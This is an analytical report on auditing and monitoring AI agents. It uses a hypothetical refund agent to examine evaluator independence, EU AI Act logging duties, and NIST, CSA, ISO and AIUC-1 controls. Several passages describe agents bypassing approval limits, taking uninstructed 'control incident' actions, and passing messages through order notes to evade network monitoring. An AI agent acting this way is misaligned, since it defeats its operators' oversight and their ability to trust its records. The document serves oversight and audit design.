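AI companies have begun to offer outside evaluators more access. Anthropic has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

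Wide access also creates a risk, since an auditor with a copy of the retailer's traces holds thousands of customers' complaints and addresses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites an argument by Carly Tryens that rules on AI audits call for security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. Tryens favours secure enclaves as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. The retailer could do something similar but simpler by letting the auditor run the matching program on the retailer's machines and take away only the counts and the 60 exceptions. The auditor would have to bring the program and load the ledger itself, or the retailer could influence the result.

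### One date, a period or continuous checks

Many business customers ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and results. An organisation can also run automated checks continuously, with or without an auditor.

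The three-hour failure on 18 November shows the difference:

| Approach | Would it reveal the failure? | When the retailer would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Review on 30 November | No, because recording works on that day | Never |
| Type II audit of the six months to 30 November | Yes, if the auditor matches every refund; unlikely if the auditor samples days | Probably January or later |
| Automated matching every night | Yes, because about an eighth of that day's refunds have no trace | 19 November |

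Sampling is a weakness in the second row. If the auditor picks 25 of the 183 days at random, the chance of including 18 November is about 14%. Sampling made sense when people compared paper records by hand, but a program can match six months of refunds in minutes, so the auditor has little reason to sample them. Sampling still makes sense for work that needs judgement, such as re-deciding closed flags.

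Automated checks are fast, but the retailer runs them, and an update can disable them as easily as it disabled the traces. They also can't judge whether an explanation is honest. I expect the best arrangement is nightly matching by the retailer, with an outside auditor who confirms that the matching ran every night and removes a few records from a copy to test whether it detects the gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous outside assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, for the companies that build the most advanced models, but that would be excessive for most shops.

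A customer who receives a SOC 2 Type II report should also check what it covers. The supplier describes its own controls and chooses which topics to include besides security, so a clean report may contain no test of agent monitoring. The report can also leave out the controls of other companies the supplier relies on, such as the model provider. The period it covers ends on a fixed date, and suppliers often cover the months since then with a letter from their own management that no auditor has tested.

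### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The retailer chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, so the auditor has a financial reason to be lenient. New laws may leave this arrangement in place. MINT Research describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that from January 2028 will require developers of the most advanced AI models to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

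An evaluator can also depend on a company in other ways. METR says on its home page that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges adds that METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for accountants applied, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

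These ties have not stopped METR from publishing unwelcome results, including some involving OpenAI. The concern about revocable access is harder to dismiss, because an honest evaluator can lose access as easily as a lenient one.

Control over publication raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't tell how many reviews a company has vetoed. The reviewers expect future reviews to have different terms.

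Some of the influence is subtler. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that the evaluators left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to their main assessment, and that they set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions. METR stands by its conclusions but calls for clearer standards. Leaving out weak claims is normal care, but outsiders can't tell it from leniency, which is a good reason to agree on disclosure rules before the work starts.

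Several groups have proposed conditions for evaluators' independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also rules out other significant business with the company and any payment that depends on the findings. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, which a veto like Anthropic's would not allow.

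A flat fee would meet the letter's conditions and is probably the only practical option for a retailer. The retailer could agree to the fee in advance for two or three years, with no right to cancel after a bad result, and let the auditor send the full report directly to customers who ask for it. It should also avoid hiring the company that sold it the monitor. Apollo Research, for example, both evaluates AI models and offers a monitoring product called Watcher, so a company that relies on Watcher should hire a different auditor.

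A precise requirement leaves the auditor less room for leniency, because anyone comparing the ledger with the traces would count the same 60 missing refunds. The auditor has much more discretion over which violations to plant and whether to investigate nine refunds that fall within the allowance. The contract should leave both decisions to the auditor and include a few paid days for investigating any mismatches.

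## How European law and standards require logging

The retailer set the requirements that its auditor tested, but the European Union's AI Act will make record-keeping and monitoring legal duties for some AI systems. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For the refund agent, the builder is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. A retailer that built its own agent and ran it under its own name would be both.

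These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the refund agent almost certainly isn't one.

### Four articles on records and monitoring

*Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor its operation. A substantial modification is a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

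Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the article leaves the choice of events open.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Period |
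|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record relevant events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, and keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months for logs |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, under a written plan | The system's lifetime |

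The six-month retention period is a minimum. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) and *Article 26* (European Commission edition) both require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions can meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

Article 26 also requires a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, to inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay" and suspend use. An auditor would have to decide how much delay is undue. The Australian addendum's AGT.8.1 contains no equivalent duty to notify or suspend use.

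*Article 72* requires the provider to analyse, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems. *Recital 155*, part of the Act's preamble, extends this to other devices and software. The analysis for the refund agent could cover the subscriptions agent, since both might refund the same charge.

A 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a template for the provider's monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. According to the amendment's preamble, this gives providers more flexibility. The change may also make different providers' plans harder to compare.

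### Which agents are high-risk

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*.

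An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself, but must document it and register the system. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

These invented agents show how the rules would probably apply:

| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
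| Issues retail refunds | No | Retail refunds are not an Annex III use, and the agent is not a safety component |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is an Annex III use, and ranking people this way involves profiling |
| Books interviews for applicants whom staff have chosen | Probably not | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Grades employees on how well they review refunds | Yes | Employee evaluation is an Annex III use |

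A retailer might not expect the last row to apply to its monitoring tool. A simple count of how often employee 2207 rejects a refund is not an AI system. But if the retailer used an AI model to grade that employee's decisions, the monitoring tool could be high-risk even though the refund agent is not.

Scoring customers for fraud would not by itself make the refund agent high-risk, because the rule on profiling only removes an exemption from systems that Annex III already covers. The amount of money an agent handles doesn't make it high-risk either, so an agent could issue millions of euros in refunds without any logging duty under these four articles.

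### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending regulation that postponed Articles 6, 12, 19 and 26. These articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The regulation's preamble cites the late arrival of standards and national authorities as reasons.

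Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the article that defines them does not yet apply.

If a provider sells a system before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The same rule covers later units of the same type and model, as long as one unit was lawfully sold before that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

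This exemption suits a machine with a fixed design better than an agent. The refund agent's builder released version 3.3 in November, and the model provider can replace the model with a newer one without changing its name. The preamble does not explain whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. A builder that wants to rely on the exemption should at least keep a dated record of every change to the model, instructions and tools.

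### From a legal goal to a technical requirement

Article 12 requires logging that suits the system's purpose and leaves the detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write these at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless evidence shows otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show compliance another way.

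Much of the technical content comes from a third layer, the international standards of ISO and IEC. The international text specifies the technology, while the European text fits it to the law and includes an annex that maps its clauses to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this division to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice.

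The draft European standard for logging is prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It lists ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, as a normative reference, which makes some or all of that document's content a requirement. A provider that wants the presumption of conformity will therefore have to follow both.

Neither prEN 18229-1 nor ISO/IEC 24970 was final in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC had sent prEN 18229-1 to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft, according to Smith. Even if prEN 18229-1 comes out on time, providers of Annex III systems will have only six months to apply it before their duties begin. The Commission must also cite it before anyone can rely on the presumption of conformity.

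Only parts of the two drafts are public, so builders, including small ones, may have to buy the rest to find out in detail what the law requires of their logs.

### What the European draft covers

CEN-CENELEC defines an event broadly, as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. The four refunds from the November audit that never reached customers are therefore events. An ordinary trace has no span for something that didn't happen, so the builder would need a rule such as "record an event if the payment has not cleared within three days".

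The draft's examples of events are mostly about machines: sensor readings, processor use, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. The definition is wide enough to include payments and human approvals, but neither is among the examples, so a builder who worked only from those could easily leave them out.

The draft's definition of traceability is more useful to an auditor. Someone must be able to reconstruct a "sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the automatic logs. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor can test this by choosing some runs and trying to reconstruct such an account from their logs.

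However, the definition relies on the system's own logs. Zhao proved that such logs cannot show that the agent did nothing else, so the auditor would still need the payment company's ledger, which the definition doesn't mention.

The provider must also decide how much traceability the system needs by answering questions about each hazardous situation it has identified. The first is whether any associated harm is irreversible. If so, logs must remain available until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may take much longer than six months. For example, if the refund agent emailed a customer's new address to a violent former partner, it might take a year for anyone to connect the email to the resulting harm.

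CEN-CENELEC limits harm to injury, damage to health and interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. A €340 refund without approval costs the retailer money but would not normally be a harm under this definition. Disclosing a customer's address would be, and so would refusing refunds to customers of one ethnic group. A builder could therefore follow the draft carefully and have no reason under it to log approvals of refunds above €250.

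The other clauses cover the subjects below. The right-hand column gives illustrations for the refund agent.

| Clause | Subject | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Identifying events to log, and reassessing them continually | Add events when the agent gains a store credit tool |
| 5.4 | Storage, retention, protection and privacy | Decide how long to keep messages and who can delete them |
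| 5.5 | Events that reveal hazards and modifications, and events for monitoring by provider and deployer | Record each outgoing message, each new model version and each refusal that staff overturn |
| 5.6 | Remote biometric identification | None |
| 6 | Technical documentation and instructions for use | Tell the retailer which events to check |

### What the international standard adds

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The choice of verb often determines whether an auditor can fail anyone under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that national bodies voted on from November 2025 to February 2026.

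For example, a log entry "can" include a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. Entries about events "should" have timestamps. Systems "shall" link related events, but only if doing so is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The refund agent's auditor needs the link between an approval and a payment, but a builder could leave it out by arguing that any one of those conditions isn't met.

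Three things can trigger logging: ordinary operation, such as errors and user requests; automated monitoring, such as the detection of attacks or bias; and human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the information to record, much of which concerns errors, including failed operations, retries, fallback measures and escalation. These records would describe a failed refund call well. An unapproved refund that succeeds produces no error, so the builder would have to record it under another trigger, such as the outcome of a user's request.

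The draft also covers monitoring the logging component itself for anomalies. This monitoring could have detected the refund agent's recording failure on 18 November.

Its documentation requirements are easier to audit. As applicable, the system's technical documentation must:

- explain and justify how the provider decided which events were relevant and which to log;
- recommend how often to monitor those events, and how widely;
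- justify the accuracy of timestamps;
- specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory.

ISO/IEC also defines monitoring as ongoing observation and assessment of a system's behaviour, outputs and context. Under this definition, unlike NIST's, recording traces that nobody reads does not count as monitoring.

### Dated and undated references

When prEN 18229-1 cites a dated edition of another standard, only that edition applies; otherwise, the latest edition applies, including any amendments.

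Suppose ISO/IEC publishes a first edition of its logging standard in 2027 and a second in 2030 that also covers approvals and hand-offs between agents. If CEN-CENELEC's text made a dated reference to the 2027 edition, a provider could ignore the additions and keep its presumption of conformity until CEN-CENELEC revised it, and regulators would be relying on an outdated standard in the meantime.

If the reference were undated, the additions would apply to users of the European standard as soon as ISO/IEC published them. The provider might have to change its software even though no EU institution had considered the new text. An auditor who later examined the provider's 2030 logs would also have to work out which edition applied in each month.

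CEN-CENELEC's draft has a dash where the year of ISO/IEC 24970 would be. In standards notation, the dash marks a dated reference to a document that isn't published yet, so a year should eventually replace it. A dated reference seems the better choice for a text with legal effect, because providers and auditors need to know exactly what it requires. CEN-CENELEC could limit the risk of the cited edition becoming outdated by committing to review the reference every two years.

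OpenTelemetry changed its AI conventions in five successive releases, so an undated reference to them could have changed a provider's duties five times. According to VDE, ISO/IEC 24970 imposes no fixed data structure and offers only a sample. It should therefore go out of date more slowly, but two builders who follow it could produce logs that are hard to compare.

prEN 18229-1 also has normative references to draft standards on quality management and risk management. The reference to risk management may matter most for agents, since the provider's risk assessment determines much of what the log contains.

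### The refund agent as a high-risk system

Suppose the law did class the refund agent as high-risk, and the builder first sold it in 2028. The duties would then work as follows:

1. The builder's risk assessment identifies hazards, such as disclosing a customer's address or refusing refunds unfairly.
2. The builder decides how much traceability each hazard requires. Disclosing an address can do irreversible harm, so the builder might set log retention at 24 months.
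3. The builder chooses the events to log, such as each read of a customer's details, each outgoing message and each refusal, and documents its reasons.
4. The builder writes instructions that tell the retailer what to check and how often.
5. The retailer monitors the agent on that basis, keeps the logs it controls and reports problems.
6. The builder analyses data from all the retailers that use the agent, then updates its risk assessment.

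The fourth step largely determines whether anyone can audit the retailer's monitoring, because Article 26 requires the retailer to base that monitoring on the provider's instructions. An auditor could test an instruction such as "Within a day, compare the recipient of every message with the customer whose data it contains", whereas "Monitor the agent regularly" would leave the retailer with a duty as vague as AGT.8.1. The documentation requirement in ISO/IEC 24970 should encourage builders to write testable instructions.

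The retailer might also have to change its retention policy. The earlier suggestion was to delete the full text of messages after 90 days for privacy reasons. If those messages were part of the automatic logs, that would be too soon unless data protection law required it. The builder could avoid this problem by designing the system to log salted hashes of the messages instead of their text.

The 2026 amendments may help when records are spread across several companies. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The refund agent's builder could use this agreement to learn when a supplier changes the model offered under the same name. The duty less clearly covers the payment company's ledger, because that company works for the retailer and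 the agreement is meant to help the builder comply.

### What an auditor could test

An auditor could test much of this, but usually against choices that the provider had made.

| Duty | What an auditor could test | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recording | Issue a test refund and look for every event that the documentation lists | Which events are on the list |
| Retention | Ask for the logs of a day just under six months ago | Whether the system's purpose calls for a longer period |
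| Traceability | Reconstruct several runs and confirm the agent's version and purpose | How much traceability each hazard requires |
| Failure handling | Fill the log memory on a test system and compare its reaction with the documentation | Whether the agent stops or continues without a log |
| Deployer's monitoring | Compare the retailer's checks with the instructions | How demanding the instructions are |
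| Monitoring after sale | Check that the planned data arrived and that someone analysed it | Which data the plan includes |

None of the four articles sets a figure for completeness, detection rate or time to detection. By contrast, Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", although providers choose the values themselves. Lawmakers could have required providers to set thresholds for monitoring in the same way.

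The recording failure on 18 November shows the effect of this omission. An auditor could probably fault the builder, because version 3.3 did not record events that the builder had documented it would record. The retailer would not have breached its retention duty, because it kept every log the agent generated. Whether 51 unrecorded refunds out of 12,000 are too many would depend on what the builder had written down beforehand.

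Deployers can also find it difficult to show that people oversee a system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns them that an organisational chart doesn't show this. It recommends identifying who reviews the system, what authority they have, when they intervene and how they escalate problems. It also recommends recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which such logs may not capture. For the coffee-machine refund, the log would contain employee 2207's approval but might not show what the employee saw on screen. The paper's argument is good advice on what to log but less convincing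 as a reading of the law, because biometric identification is the only use for which Article 12 explicitly requires a record of the people who check results.

A provider that chooses which events to log also pays for the logging, so it might prefer a short list. Authorities can reject a poor risk assessment, but only if they examine it. CEN-CENELEC could reduce this conflict of interest by setting a minimum list of events for systems that act through tools, as the Act already does for biometric identification. The list could include every payment, deletion, outgoing message and human approval, each with a reference that lets an auditor find the same action in another party's records.

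## How control catalogues, overlays and certifications can refer to monitoring requirements

The refund agent falls outside the EU AI Act's logging duties, but other frameworks may apply to it. US federal agencies must apply a government catalogue of security controls to their systems, and a business customer may refuse to buy an agent that has no certificate. The retailer or the builder would then have to show that the agent's monitoring meets requirements written for thousands of different systems.

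Such a text rarely contains a complete requirement like the one for the €250 limit. European standards can make another document binding through a normative reference, but most of the other frameworks use looser methods.

| How the framework takes in a monitoring requirement | Real case | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Controls with blanks, which an overlay can fill for one kind of system | NIST SP 800-53 | Whether the organisation filled the blanks and kept to its entries |
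| Practices tagged with another framework's codes | The October 2026 key practices from three US agencies | Whether the organisation has evidence under each code |
| Controls with auditing guidelines | The AI Controls Matrix | Whether the organisation passes each step of the guideline |
| A management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the organisation decided what to log and followed its decision |
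| Certification of agents against listed evidence | AIUC-1 | Whether the listed evidence exists |

### Six audit controls and their blanks

NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, is the catalogue that US agencies use. Many of its controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. The codes for its logging controls begin with AU, for "audit". The right-hand column below fills in the blanks with invented values for the refund agent.

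| Control | Duty, shortened | The retailer's entries |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | List the types of event the system can log and those it will log, justify the choice, and review it at set intervals | Refund calls, limit checks, approvals, outgoing messages, reads of customers' details, refusals and configuration changes, every time; review each quarter and whenever the agent gains a tool |
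| AU-3, content of records | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved | No blank; an optional extension, AU-3(1), has one for further details, such as the amount, order number, approver and policy version |
| AU-6, review of records | Review records at set intervals for signs of specified activity, and report to specified people | Within an hour of each payment; unapproved refunds that take an order above €250; the refunds supervisor and the head of customer service |
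| AU-9, protection of records | Prevent unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and alert specified people to any that occur | The head of IT security and the outside party that holds the hourly hashes |
| AU-11, retention | Keep records for a set period | 24 months for fields; 90 days for full text, or until any dispute ends |
| AU-12, generation of records | Have specified components generate the records, and let specified people choose what each one logs | The agent software, every sub-agent and the approval system; the security team, but not the agent's operators |

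With these entries, AU-6 comes close to the model requirement for the €250 limit. If the blanks were filled with "every year" and "unusual activity" instead, it would be about as hard to fail as Australia's AGT.8.1. A body that adopts the catalogue can prevent such weak entries by filling in the blanks itself. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, has set the interval in AU-6 at "at least weekly".

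None of the six controls has a blank for completeness or detection rate. The retailer could put these measures in CA-7, a continuous monitoring control with a blank for the metrics an organisation will track. It should also apply AU-5, which requires an alert within a set time when logging fails. If the retailer had set that time to one hour, it would have failed AU-5 on 18 November, when the agent recorded nothing for three hours and no alert went out.

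No control specifically covers comparing the traces with the payment company's ledger, either. An extension of AU-6 requires organisations to correlate records held in different places, which an assessor could read as including the ledger. But it doesn't require that anyone outside the agent's team write any of those records, so correlating two of the retailer's own logs would probably satisfy it.

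### How an assessor tests the entries

The companion volume, SP 800-53A, breaks each control into statements that an assessor marks "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Each blank has its own statement, so an organisation that leaves one empty has already failed part of the control. For AU-6, the assessor of the refund agent would determine whether the retailer:

1. has defined how often it reviews the records;
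2. has defined the activity it looks for;
3. has defined who receives the findings;
4. reviews the records that often, for that activity;
5. reports the findings to those people;
6. adjusts the amount of review when the risk changes.

The assessor can examine documents, interview staff or test the mechanism, and chooses how deeply to look and how many items to include. These choices could change the result for the fourth statement. An assessor who read the procedure and looked at ten flags from November would probably mark it satisfied, but one who took refunds from the ledger and looked for the review of each would find 60 that the monitor never checked.

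SP 800-53A gives an assessor firm grounds to fail an organisation that does not meet its own entry, but not one that set a weak entry and met it. In a US agency, a senior official must accept the remaining risk before a system goes into use, and can refuse if the entries are too weak. A retailer that adopts the catalogue voluntarily has no such official unless it appoints one.

### The overlay for agents

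An overlay could settle many of these entries for all agents of one kind. NIST began work on overlays for AI in 2025. According to an annotated outline from NIST (2026), an overlay can contain a full set of controls with parameter values and gives communities a chance to agree on a starting point. NIST plans an overview and four volumes, including NISTIR 8605D, which would cover single agents and groups of agents.

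No draft of that volume exists yet. NIST had planned to publish drafts of the overview and the volume on predictive AI by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the January outline for predictive AI.

Predictive AI means models that forecast or score. The outline's two examples are predicting when machines will fail and screening job applicants. For each of 11 controls, the outline marks whether the overlay changes the requirement, fills in a blank or adds to the discussion. The overlay adds discussion to all 11, fills in a blank in only one and changes no requirements.

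The exception is RA-05, on vulnerability scanning. The outline proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The last of these still leaves the organisation to choose the interval. The first two are more useful, because an organisation would have to scan after replacing a model whatever interval it had chosen. An agent overlay could do the same for AU-6 by requiring a review after every change to the model, instructions or tools, and within 24 hours of any payment or deletion.

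A control's discussion text is weaker because it explains the control without adding requirements. In the discussion of AC-06, which covers limiting access, NIST suggests that organisations "consider" unique, non-shared identities for some parts of an AI system. An agency could still comply if it considered this and decided to keep a shared account.

The outline lists almost 50 further controls for possible inclusion. AU-2, AU-6 and CA-7 are among them, but AU-3, AU-9, AU-11 and AU-12 are not. The missing four would still apply, because NIST assumes that the organisation already has NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems in place. However, the organisation would get no AI-specific advice on matters such as how long to keep prompts.

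NIST's method of selecting controls may be a bigger problem for agents. It starts from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and each of the 11 controls lists the attacks it addresses. An agent volume that used only this method could easily leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as the refund agent paying out €340 without approval because an update broke the limit check. NIST should therefore add a list of harmful actions that an agent can take without being attacked.

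### The term "super intelligence"

NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST left its earlier publications unchanged. In documents from these agencies, "super intelligence" therefore covers a refund agent as well as the most capable models.

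A framework that refers to these documents by title may now confuse its readers, though this is mostly a nuisance. On 9 December, NIST (2026) published a draft replacement for its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 under a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. If a contract requires a supplier to follow "the NIST AI framework", the parties may soon disagree about which version it means. Citing a document number and version avoids the problem.

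### Practices tagged with codes

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents do not act as intended or authorised. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. Two of the practices cover monitoring for unexpected activity and validating the monitors, and another covers collecting and keeping evidence.

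The agencies tag many of the detailed steps with codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes that many companies already report against:

| Step, shortened | Code |
|---|---|
| Limit each agent's access to what its task needs | PR.AA-05 |
| Limit communication between agents to intended channels | PR.IR-01 |
| Restrict ways to copy a model or run it unmonitored | ID.RA-05, PR.IR-01 |
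| Route necessary network access through a monitored gateway | PR.IR-01 |
| Give agents instructions that state the scope and limits of the task | None |

The codes save work because a company that already has evidence for PR.AA-05 can extend it to agents instead of starting a new file. But meeting a code does not show that a company has taken a particular step. Three quite different steps share PR.IR-01, which covers the protection of networks from unauthorised use. A company with a good firewall could report that it meets PR.IR-01 while its agents pass messages to one another through order notes. An auditor therefore has to test the step itself and use the code only to find related evidence.

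The agencies also define a control incident, which NIST's attack-based outline does not include. In a control incident, an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The refund agent would cause a control incident if it ignored the approval rule without any prompting and the amount were large enough to be significant, but not if a customer tricked it into paying, because the instruction would then have come from an adversary.

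A monitor usually can't distinguish these cases when it raises a flag, since both produce the same refund call. The retailer should flag both and have a reviewer classify them later. A framework that required monitoring only for control incidents would give companies a reason to blame customers for doubtful cases.

### Controls with auditing guidelines

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. Each control comes with steps for an auditor, which depend on the role of the company being audited. The retailer would use the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), and the company behind the model would use the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*. Separate guidelines are sensible when records are spread over several companies, because an auditor can see which part of a control each company has to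 show.

Sixteen controls cover logging and monitoring. LOG-09 reads in full: "Generate audit records containing relevant security information." That requirement alone would be nearly impossible to fail, but its guideline adds interviews and 16 things to inspect. For example, the auditor must verify that logs capture the event type, time, actor and source, and must check the "completeness of AI application log records by sampling user interaction trails".

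That is a real test, but the guideline gives no sample size or pass mark and doesn't require an outside record. An auditor who drew the sample from the refund agent's traces could not find the 60 refunds missing from them. An auditor who drew 25 refunds from the payment company's ledger would have only about a 12% chance of picking at least one of the 60.

LOG-14 would serve the retailer's customers better. It covers failures of the monitoring system and requires organisations to "provide immediate notification to the accountable party". Its guideline includes checking that the system detects dropped events, that unanswered alerts escalate automatically, and that staff regularly test the detection. LOG-14 sets no time limit for "immediate", but the retailer heard nothing about the failure of 18 November until the audit, so any auditor could find that the requirement was not met.

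The logging controls fit a chatbot better than an agent. LOG-15 and LOG-16 require organisations to log the inputs and outputs of AI models, including their content, but none of the 16 controls mentions payments, deletions or human approvals. The closest provision is in the guideline for LOG-16, under which outputs that trigger actions should be traceable. LOG-15 also requires the content of all inputs to be logged, but its guideline tells auditors to check that logs leave out sensitive personal data unless the AI needs it. Customers' complaints are full of such data, so the retailer would have to redact them before logging them.

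Two controls elsewhere in the matrix address agents directly. AIS-11 reads "Establish security boundaries for agents", and one of its steps is to check that the customer monitors agents for policy violations. IAM-18 restricts agents to the tools they need, but its five steps for customers' auditors concern consent preferences, identity mapping and anonymisation. None of them involves checking which tools an agent can call, so an auditor who followed them exactly would pass a refund agent with access to the payroll system. The mismatch is probably an editing error.

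Guidelines help most when an auditor treats them as a minimum. They make two auditors more likely to look at the same things, but a long list of documents to inspect can use up the time the auditor needs for matching records.

### A management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. A certificate shows that the organisation has a working process for setting policies, assessing risks, choosing controls and correcting mistakes. It does not show that a particular agent is safe or well monitored.

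Control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to decide at which stages of an AI system's life to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. The organisation also lists which of the standard's controls it applies and justifies any it leaves out. Separately, the standard requires it to determine what to monitor, how and when.

Vendors disagree about what this means in an audit. AgenticRail's *ISO 42001 A.6.2.8* argues that the standard doesn't require signed logs or records made before an action, so auditors can't insist on either, and that they currently accept dashboards and the agent's own reports. ISMS.online says that only tamper-proof logs with reliable timestamps and identified actors can withstand scrutiny. Both companies sell compliance products, and each account gives readers a reason to buy one.

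AgenticRail seems more accurate about the control itself, but it overlooks the rest of the standard. If the retailer's risk assessment identifies altered logs as a serious risk and its procedure requires hourly hashes, the auditor can fail the retailer for missing hashes. The auditor would have little basis for failing a retailer that never identified the risk, unless its risk assessment was plainly inadequate.

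The standard is therefore a good place to require that someone decides on, reviews and improves the monitoring. The retailer could adopt the eight model requirements as its procedure, and the ISO auditor could check whether it follows them. But a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the retailer adopted them or wrote only "keep logs".

### Certification for agents

AIUC-1 is a certification standard specifically for AI agents, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Its logging control, E015, has three parts in the undated copy that myctrl.tools reproduces:

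| Part | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| E015.1 | Core | Enough detail to investigate incidents and explain the agent's behaviour |
| E015.2 | Core | "Appropriate" retention, access limits and removal of sensitive data |
| E015.3 | Supplemental | Logs that reveal tampering, gaps and reordering, and that others can verify |

The supplemental part "may include" protection against tampering, so a company can apparently be certified without it. It seems this protection should be mandatory for an agent that moves money, because an auditor can't rely much on records that the company could have edited, and even a small firm can set up an append-only log at little cost.

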